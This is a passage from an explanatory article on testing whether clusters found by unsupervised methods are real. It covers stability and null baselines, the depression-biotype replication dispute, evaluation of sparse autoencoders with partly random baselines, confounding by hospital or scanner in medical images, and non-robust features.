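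That choice was reasonable because the team wanted to find new groupings, and it shows a limit of using stability to choose between clusterings, since the most stable split may just be the most obvious one. Average stability can also hide large differences between clusters. When the team counted how often each pair of stars was grouped together across different preparations of the data, three of the eight clusters held together well and two varied a lot. It therefore makes sense to report stability for each cluster separately.

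Chang and colleagues also warn against choosing settings by how well the results agree with prior knowledge. This warning is especially important for clusters that experts can't interpret. If a team tries 20 settings and keeps the one whose clusters look most like types X and Y, any later agreement with pathologists is partly a result of that choice. The team may also have discarded clusters that pathologists would have missed.

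### Predicting the clusters of held-out items

Another test uses held-out data. Chang and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random before doing anything else. They split theirs into 2,628 stars for training and 658 for testing, then clustered each part separately. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, to predict the training clusters from the chemical measurements, and used it to assign each test star to one of those clusters. They then computed the ARI between these assignments and the clusters found in the test data.

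A high ARI means that the boundaries in one part of the data reappear in the other. The results again differed between clusters. For one of the eight, every test star that the classifier assigned to it also belonged to the corresponding test cluster. The team used both stability and held-out prediction to judge four of the eight robust enough to interpret.

They also describe the chemistry of these stars as a continuous spectrum of age and metal content. This is consistent with a recurring boundary, because a boundary can recur even where the data have no gap.

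### High scores on a line with no groups

The simplest example is a set of points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which almost no one would say contains groups. k-means with two clusters still splits the points near the middle. The variance is $1/12$ over the whole range and $1/48$ within each half, so the two clusters explain 75% of the variance.

The silhouette is also high. A point at position $x$ in the left half is on average $x^2+(\tfrac12-x)^2$ from the other points in that half, and $\tfrac34-x$ from the points in the right half. The mean silhouette is therefore

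$$2\int_0^{1/2}\left(1-\frac{x^2+(\frac12-x)^2}{\frac34-x}\right)dx=2-\tfrac54\ln 3\approx0.63$$

The five nucleus widths, which do have a visible gap, scored only slightly higher.

The clusters are also stable, because the ends of the line determine where the cut falls, and they are the same for every sample. With 200 points, the standard error of the cut is about $1/\sqrt{12\times200}\approx0.02$. If two people each draw 200 points and cut the line, they will usually put all but about 2% of points on the same side, for an ARI of about 0.91. The held-out test gives much the same result, because a classifier trained on one sample has its boundary near 0.5, and the clusters in the other sample also meet near 0.5.

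Checking stability can expose some structureless data. If the points fill a round disc instead of a line, k-means can cut it in any direction, so two samples will often give very different halves. Instability is therefore a good reason to distrust clusters, but stability is only weak evidence that separate groups exist.

### Comparing with data that have no groups

A null baseline is the score a method gets on data that contain no groups. To estimate it, the evaluator generates many such data sets that otherwise resemble the real one, runs the same procedure on each, and counts how many score at least as well as the real data. If $b$ of $B$ artificial data sets do, the usual p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

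Evaluators must choose how the null data should resemble the real data. A popular null is a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same spread as the data, but it can mislead when the real points are spread evenly along a line. Two clusters explain 75% of the variance of the evenly spread line. For 200 points from a bell curve, they explain about 64%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the line's result is more than four standard errors higher. This is good evidence that the points don't follow a bell curve, but it doesn't prove that they form two groups. Beating a null baseline rules out only that null, so evaluators should try more than one, including an evenly spread one.

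Suppose clusters A and B of the 200 tissue images have a mean silhouette of 0.21. The evaluators generate 999 Gaussian data sets of 200 points with the same averages and correlations as the real measurements, and cluster each one. The mean silhouette is at least 0.21 in 14 of them, so $p=(14+1)/(999+1)=0.015$.

The evaluators also cluster 160 of the images, train a classifier on the result, and compare its predictions with a separate clustering of the other 40:

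| | Own cluster: A | Own cluster: B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 18 | 2 |
| Predicted B | 2 | 18 |

The ARI is 0.63, which is hard to judge on its own, so they repeat the test on the 999 artificial data sets. The median ARI there is 0.25, and 21 of the sets have an ARI of at least 0.63, which gives $p=0.022$. If evenly spread data give similar results, chance is an unlikely explanation for A and B, but the results would be just as strong if A and B came from two different scanners.

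If A and B had failed, the evaluators could not have said that they had found two types of tumour. The clusters might still have served their stated aim of separating patients by risk of recurrence, because a cut through a continuum can do that. Doctors divide patients by blood pressure, for example, which has no gap in the middle either. In that case the evaluators should also check whether the underlying measurement predicts recurrence better than the two halves do, because cutting a scale in two throws information away.

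### Subtypes of depression

A well-known study of depression shows how much these tests can matter. Drysdale and colleagues (2017) reported four "biotypes" of depression in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*. They based the biotypes on which brain regions were active together while patients lay in a scanner. Symptoms alone could not tell the biotypes apart, but the biotypes predicted how well patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain. If the biotypes are real, they are the sort of cluster that experts would miss.

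The researchers started with around 35,000 connections between brain regions in 220 patients and kept the 180 or so that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. They used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. They clustered patients on the first two such sums of connections. Four clusters gave the highest score on an internal measure that compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them.

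Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same steps as closely as they could with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, anxiety or both. The first two correlations between brain connections and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97. A conventional significance test, which ignores how the connections were chosen, gave $p<0.0001$.

The team then shuffled the symptoms between patients 1,999 times, so that any link between brain and symptoms was accidental, and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of connections. Correlations as high as 0.99 were common in the shuffled data ($p=0.64$). In patients left out of the analysis, the two correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

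The team kept 150 connections for 187 patients. Even if those connections were pure noise, a weighted sum of them fitted to any one symptom would explain about $150/186$, or 81%, of its variance, a correlation of about 0.9. Choosing the 150 best connections from more than 37,000, and fitting the symptoms' weights too, raises the correlation further.

The clusters did no better. Three clusters gave the best internal scores, with a silhouette of 0.34. Dinga and colleagues drew repeated samples of 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian with the same spread as the real data and clustered each sample. Scores as high as the real ones were common, with $p=0.19$ for the silhouette and $p=0.45$ for the score the original study had used. Leaving out a single patient also changed the results noticeably. The original study had tested stability too, but only after choosing the connections and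 computing the weighted sums, so its test could not detect instability in those steps.

This is strong evidence against the procedure, but weaker evidence against the biotypes. The original patients were in an active episode of depression that had resisted treatment. By contrast, 30% of the Dutch sample were not depressed when scanned, and a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression, although excluding those with only anxiety led to similar conclusions. A test on 187 patients could also miss overlapping groups. Drysdale and colleagues had also assigned 92 more patients to biotypes using only their brain scans, and found symptom profiles similar to those in the first group. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would be impossible without some real link between connectivity and symptoms. But such a link doesn't require four distinct types, because patients at opposite ends of a continuum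 would also differ in their symptoms.

Later studies disagree on the number of subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a 2024 review, lists studies that found two, three and four. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a study that found two in 1,148 patients. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* started from brain circuits chosen in advance on theoretical grounds and found six subtypes in 801 patients. The six differed in symptoms, performance on behavioural tests and response to treatment. Most recently, *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reported three subtypes in each of two data sets.

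These studies used different patients, measurements and algorithms, so they could all be describing something real. But we would also expect different numbers of subtypes if researchers were dividing a continuum in different places. Finding three subtypes in two data sets is better evidence than finding three in one, but a continuum with the same shape in both could also produce that result.

### Making part of the method random

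Evaluators can use another kind of null baseline for an SAE, an unsupervised method that breaks a language model's activity into features. They keep the real data but make part of the SAE random. If the partly random SAE scores as well as the normal one, the score isn't evidence that the normal SAE learned the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four designs of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data, but nobody knows the right values for a real language model.

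In one version, all the features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. BatchTopK closely matched 3 of them. The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of the true features.

In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what happens in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Given the range of frequencies in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can get a good reconstruction score while missing nearly all the others.

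That explanation doesn't cover the version with equal frequencies, where three designs must have found other directions that also reconstructed the data fairly well. Either way, good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on real language models with three partly random ones. An SAE's encoder decides how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The first baseline had random directions that stayed fixed while the encoder learned. The second let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The third had a random, fixed encoder and learned only the activation thresholds and the directions.

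Besides explained variance, the team used three scores that researchers often take as signs of good features:

- Interpretability: how accurately a language model can predict, from a written description of a feature, which passages activate it.
- Probing: how accurately the single most relevant feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review.
- Editing: whether changing the features for "Paris" makes the language model place Paris in Japan, while leaving other facts about Paris alone.

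The best partly random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
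| Random, fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random, fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The team also compared baselines with trained SAEs across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using three training runs of each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training clearly helps, but often less than one would expect if these scores depended on finding the right features.

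The editing result seems the least convincing of the three, because the baseline that matched the trained SAE was not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. That is high, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction restricted this way has essentially no chance of closely matching a given feature, but it could learn a substantial part of one. When the directions were completely random and fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55.

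Even 0.55 may overstate how well the baseline works. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, but those SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than an edit that did nothing.

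The interpretability and probing results are harder to dismiss. An SAE with 73,728 features has so many that some will match a concept by chance. The baselines were also trained on real language-model activity, which is highly organised, and a random slice through organised data may still be easy to describe. A readable feature can therefore come from the data, the number of features or the training, and a high average score doesn't show which.

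Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, but it also limits one of their conclusions. TopK did best on the synthetic data, but its partly random versions were competitive on real models, so they infer that its advantage was an artefact of the synthetic setup. If the scores on real models can't show whether an SAE has found true features, TopK may still have found them there.

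Anyone who proposes a new SAE should train the three baselines on the same data, apply the same scores, repeat the runs, and report the gap for each score separately. The same approach works for other unsupervised methods. For example, one could replace the trained network in the mesothelioma atlas with an untrained one and see how many of the 47 clusters still look meaningful.

### Do SAE features recur?

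An SAE starts from random numbers, so one can train it twice on the same data with different random seeds and count the features that return. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 and found that only about 30% of features were shared, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points by then. This suggests that SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features partly because they can explain most of the variance without moving their directions far.

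The features that don't recur may matter less than their number suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that features that depend on the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and tend to lie together in small subspaces that do recur. For example, two SAEs might find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions. It would then be reasonable to study the plane, but not to interpret each direction separately, because the pair of directions depends on the seed.

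Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (pieces of text) with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met this test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's even with much less data, so an SAE can reach nearly the same reconstruction score with mostly different features.

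Agreement looks much better if a match only requires that a feature's encoder and decoder have the same partner, however dissimilar. By that definition, even the SAE with 5 million tokens had a match in 67% of cases. But such partners can be very different. In one example, a feature for the word "average" was paired with a feature for mathematical formatting. The stricter figures might also be somewhat too high, because two of the three example pairs have the same position in both SAEs' lists of features, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random initialization.

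Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. This result fits the synthetic experiment in which SAEs found only the common features, and implies that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.

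They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

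These results can't be compared directly with the 30% for different seeds, because the models were different and a much larger SAE offers more possible matches for each feature in a small one. But the results do show that not all features are unstable. Common features were more likely to persist, so a claim about a common feature that recurs at every SAE size has more support than a claim about a rare one from a single SAE.

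The comparison with principal components addresses the objection that the collections of text were simply similar. But as with the line, the shape of the data could make the same directions recur even if the model doesn't use them as units. A stricter null would be to train SAEs on structureless vectors with the same variances and correlations, and count how many of their features match.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

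All of this depends on scores that may themselves be faulty. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, in three ways. He scored the same SAE repeatedly to measure noise, checked whether scores improved during training, and used synthetic data to see whether better SAEs scored higher. (Two of the six measures need real text and could not be part of the synthetic test.)

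Two measures failed badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal is meant to test whether disabling a few features can remove a bias from a classifier. In the synthetic test, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored worse on it than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation is meant to test whether disabling the features for one category leaves other categories intact. Its scores fell as training went on, and at its usual setting they had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features.

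Probing did better. When it used one feature at a time, its correlation with the quality of the SAE was 0.70 for features that the SAE had room to learn and about zero for features that it didn't, as it should be for a valid measure. But probing is noisy. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before one can be confident that the difference is more than noise, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the sanity checks is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but the near tie could still partly reflect the test's limited ability to detect small differences. A newer version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5 can detect differences as small as 0.004, so it would be a better choice for repeating the comparison.

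Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the synthetic experiments had shown to be a poor guide to recovery. On the original one-feature probing test, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

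Average interpretability scores can also mislead because they usually give every feature the same weight, even though some features are active far more often and more strongly than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contribute most to the total activity were systematically less interpretable and more redundant. An SAE could therefore have an average interpretability of 0.90 while the features that contribute most score much lower. Evaluators should report activity-weighted scores alongside the plain average, and compute both for the partly random baselines.

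## Check whether the clusters track the data collection or cues people cannot see

Clusters A and B are probably not due to chance, but they could still reflect a difference between two scanners. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, an article on bias in medical AI, describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital each X-ray came from. Even those models had diagnoses to learn from, while an unsupervised model has no labels to indicate that a tumour matters more than a stain.

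Evaluators can check for this problem by comparing the clusters with every recorded circumstance of the data collection, trying to predict those circumstances, and re-clustering the data from each site separately. They can also alter suspected cues to see whether the clusters remain.

### Compare the clusters with the records

The records might include the hospital, scanner model, staining batch, date, file format and image size. The evaluators cross-tabulate each one with the clusters. For the hospitals, suppose they find:

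| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cluster B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If A stands for Hospital 1 and B for Hospital 2, the two groupings agree on 160 of 200 images, so $\kappa=(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.60$. They both put the same $2\binom{80}{2}+2\binom{20}{2}=6{,}700$ pairs together, which gives

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{6{,}700-4{,}925}{9{,}900-4{,}925}\approx0.36$$

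The kappa between the two pathologists was 0.70, so the clusters match the hospitals almost as well as the pathologists match each other. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this match. If the clusters were unrelated to the hospitals, cluster A would contain about 50 images from Hospital 1, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

Weaker associations need more caution because a long list of circumstances will produce some by chance. With 20 independent and irrelevant circumstances, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%. Evaluators can allow for this by shuffling the cluster labels many times and recording the strongest association across the list each time.

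Someone who knows only an image's cluster can guess its hospital correctly 80% of the time. A classifier that uses all of the image's measurements might do much better, but its accuracy would show only that the measurements contain information about the hospital, not whether the clusters reflect it.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

The output of networks trained on tissue images usually contains information about which medical centre an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these networks on 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A simple classifier using the output of one network, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

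The team also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and defined a robustness index:

$$R=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Only the Virchow2 network scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. An algorithm that links near neighbours, like the one behind the mesothelioma atlas, could easily group such patches by centre.

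The index should be compared with a null baseline. In this data set, two patches picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. A network with random outputs would therefore score about 1, which is higher than the scores of nine of the ten real networks. Each slide also supplied ten patches, and neighbours from the same slide share both type and centre, which pulls the ratio towards 1. It would be better to leave out neighbours from the same slide and report the two counts separately.

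*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) instead uses a silhouette-type score with medical centres in place of clusters, so a high score is bad because it means the images group by centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten networks to try to remove this effect and tested them on images from 34 centres.

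### Why a link with the hospital doesn't settle the matter

The two hospitals may treat different kinds of patients. If Hospital 1 is a specialist centre that takes most of the region's aggressive tumours, clusters that perfectly reflect tumour biology could produce the same table.

Chest X-rays have a similar problem. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 of them and found more abnormalities when the beam passed through the patient from front to back than from back to front. The beam's direction changes how the image looks, but hospitals also tend to use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. The association persisted after adjustment for age, sex and other factors, but it probably still reflects both causes.

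Repeating the analysis within each site rules out differences between sites as an explanation for the result. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, did this for 117 models that detect findings in chest X-rays. All 552 Hispanic patients in their test data came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other, so comparing race groups in the pooled data would partly have meant comparing hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no significant race difference in how well any model ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it. The rate of false alarms still differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Differences within a hospital could still explain that result, so the team also repeated the tests within each X-ray view and age band.

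For the tissue images, the evaluators would re-cluster the 100 images from Hospital 1, of which 80 were in A and 20 in B, and then do the same for Hospital 2. They shouldn't rely on the ARI alone to compare the new clusters with the old ones, because k-means may put its boundary somewhere else when it is run on only one hospital's images. Suppose it divides the images from Hospital 1 into two halves, and all 20 B images fall in the same half. The ARI with the original clusters is only 0.15, but the probability that all 20 would fall in the same half by chance is less than one in five million. k-means has found the same difference and put the boundary at another point. If ten of the B images had fallen in each half, the new clusters would be unrelated to A and B, and the hospital would be a much more likely explanation for the original split.

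Even if A and B reappear within Hospital 1, they could still separate images from two scanners there. The most direct test is for Hospital 2 to cut, stain and scan new sections from tumours that Hospital 1 has already processed, which changes the processing but not the patients. If images move from A to B, the cause is either the processing or the algorithm's ordinary instability, which the evaluators can estimate by having Hospital 1 process some tumours twice. If the images stay in A, they were grouped there because of the tissue itself or something that happened to it before processing, such as the way the surgeon removed it.

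### Altering the suspected cue

Altering the images on a computer takes less work, and it can expose problems that tests on held-out data would miss. Being right for the wrong reasons is known as the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

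Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found several such cases. In one, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a newer online COVID-19 collection. They ran each X-ray through PubMedCLIP, a network trained without diagnostic labels, and trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from its output. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But it classified every NIH image correctly and wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19 from the online collection. They then traced the similarity between pairs of X-rays back to particular pixels, and found that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 images as similar partly because of text printed on them. This tracing doesn't require records of where each image came from, so it can help when those records are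 incomplete.

In another case, a simple detector of manufacturing defects flagged a product if its image was too far from images of normal products. When the team changed only the software that resized the images, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the new software produced better images. The detector had relied on pixel-level detail that the better resizing removed. Cross-validation would not have revealed this, because the same software had resized all the images.

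Similarly, the evaluators could standardise the colours of the 200 tissue images, blur the images slightly or save them all in one format, then cluster them again and compute the ARI with A and B. They would need a control, because almost any change will move some images to a different cluster. If matching the hospitals' colours lowers the ARI far more than an equally large random colour change does, the clusters depend on the colour difference between the hospitals. That wouldn't prove the clusters are an artefact, because stains make biological differences visible as colour, and correcting the colour may remove some of those differences too.

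### Recognising race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues describe the best-known case of a cue that experts can't identify. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using chest X-rays from three large data sets, and tested each network on new patients from the same data set and from the other two. This was supervised learning, but it addresses the same question of what information the images contain that people can't see.

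The networks' area under the curve (AUC) for Asian, Black and White patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 within a data set and between 0.91 and 0.98 across data sets. AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from the group than to a random patient outside it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Networks also succeeded with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

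The team then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine still worked. Degrading the images reduced performance, but seldom to chance:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
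|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | about 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Most influential regions covered | 0.67 or more |

In most cases, performance with one ninth of the image was almost as good as with the whole image. Performance also stayed high when a filter removed broad shapes and kept fine texture, even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

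The main text reports no experiment in which radiologists tried to identify race from normal X-rays, so the claim that they can't rests on professional opinion, although the filtered images strongly support it. Also, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. A smaller training set might explain the drop, but the lower AUC makes us less confident that disease plays almost no part.

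### What the networks may have used

Later work has found several possible cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites studies showing that race can be predicted from the distribution of grey levels alone, and that the X-ray view contributes a lot. It also points out that a network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease.

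In their own experiments, they trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and tested how well a small classifier could predict race from its output. The AUC was 0.64 at the original hospital and 0.62 at another. Both are much lower than the AUCs of Gichoya and colleagues, which makes sense because nobody had trained this network to recognise race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race at the second hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57 but made diagnosis worse. At the original hospital, neither change made much difference, so some of the signal must be in or near the lungs.

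Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used language models to describe differences between two sets of X-rays. When they applied their system to images that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, the system listed mostly medical devices and signs of hospital practice, such as the position of a catheter tip. It also described the Asian patients' images as normal more often. They conclude that race prediction is driven largely by non-biological confounders.

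That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The system describes how the two sets differ, but the classifier may not have used those differences. It can also report only differences that can be put into words, so it would miss a cue that nobody can see. On the team's own benchmark, its top-ranked description was correct only about 47% of the time. The presence of a catheter also doesn't easily explain why one ninth of an image is usually enough.

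Other studies suggest that the answer varies. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound worked at other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well and seemed to depend on known confounders. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, predicted patients' type of insurance with an AUC of about 0.70 and found that age, race and sex were unlikely to explain this result. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

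We think the most likely explanation is a combination of many weak cues, some from patients' bodies and others from their care or the equipment, but no study has explained AUCs above 0.95. Clusters of medical images could partly follow race or insurance without anyone noticing, so both belong on the list of circumstances to cross-tabulate.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such cues are common in ordinary image data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed these errors to "non-robust" features, which predict the correct label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Many researchers had previously seen the errors as meaningless glitches.

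Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. It is non-robust if the average becomes negative when an adversary can add the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The earlier example of 100 weak cues, which together placed 93% of items correctly, shows how a feature can be both. If an adversary shifts every cue by 0.3 standard deviations towards the wrong cluster, accuracy falls to 7%, although no single cue looks unusual. A new scanner could also happen to shift every cue by that amount towards B, which would put 93% of the items that belong in A into B.

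To test their theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered images imperceptibly until a network mislabelled them, for instance labelling a picture of a dog "cat". They then trained a second network on these images alone, keeping the wrong labels. The labels looked like mistakes to people, but the second network labelled ordinary images correctly far more often than chance, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats and the other classes. In one version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that the second network could still learn the non-robust features.

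In another experiment, they built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Networks trained on it resisted attacks better but were less accurate on ordinary images.

Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network that had seen correct ones, so knowledge could have leaked from the first network to the second. The team agreed but replied that only non-robust features could have leaked, which seems right because whatever leaked also had to work on ordinary images. A more serious limit is that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes examples that use real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. A network's sensitivity to an invisible change therefore isn't evidence that the change is informative, which has to be tested on unaltered data.

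These features are also not always completely hidden from people. Zhou and Firestone found that people shown adversarial images with a list of possible labels guessed the network's choice well above chance. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say that other researchers' comments helped to visualise some useful non-robust features.

### Artefacts can be informative

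The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed in 2020 that some non-robust features may be artefacts, by which he means systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Such features would be neither random noise nor patterns in the world itself.

An artefact can be useful to someone who understands its origin. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change, and weather radar uses the same effect to measure the speed of approaching rain. Buckner's other example is the approximation of a sudden jump in a signal by a sum of smooth waves. The sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves one adds. The overshoot helps locate the jump, but it makes the sum a poor estimate of the signal's value there.

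The same could be true of clusters. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, a cluster of portable X-rays may predict death there without being a new type of lung disease.

Buckner suggests classifying non-robust features, finding out which network designs produce them, and checking whether a feature appears under several different methods. The last suggestion works only if the methods don't share the source of the artefact, and Buckner warns that researchers may not know what to vary. The ten tissue-image networks that de Jong and colleagues tested had different designs, but all strongly encoded the medical centre. Varying the scanners and laboratories would have been a better check than adding another network.

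### Invisible cues and artefacts are separate findings

It is tempting to treat a cluster that no expert can see as an artefact, or to trust one that experts recognise at once. Both inferences are mistakes, because all four combinations occur:

| | Comes from the patient or object | Comes from collection or processing |
|---|---|---|
| People can see it | Growth patterns in prostate cancer | Text printed on an X-ray |
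| People can't readily see it | A genetic property of a tumour that a network detects in an ordinary slide | Fine pixel detail left by resizing software |

The genetic property is microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair. De Jong and colleagues mention that some networks can detect it, although pathologists struggle to see it.

The evaluators therefore need to test separately whether pathologists can see the difference between A and B and whether slide processing causes it. For the first test, they can show pathologists examples from each cluster and ask them to sort new images. For the second, they can have Hospital 2 process tumours from Hospital 1. If pathologists cannot sort the images and the tumours stay in the same clusters after Hospital 2 processes them, A and B may reflect something real that pathologists miss. If pathologists can sort the images only because one hospital's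 slides are pinker, they can interpret the clusters, but the clusters are an artefact. The evaluators would still need the patients' outcomes to check whether A and B predict recurrence within each hospital.

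## Collect expert judgements under comparable conditions

Suppose two pathologists study the 200 images and cannot tell cluster A from cluster B. The difference may be invisible to pathologists, but their failure is weak evidence of that if the algorithm measured the full image files while they saw reduced copies on a laptop, for ten seconds each, with no chance to go back.

### Competence and performance

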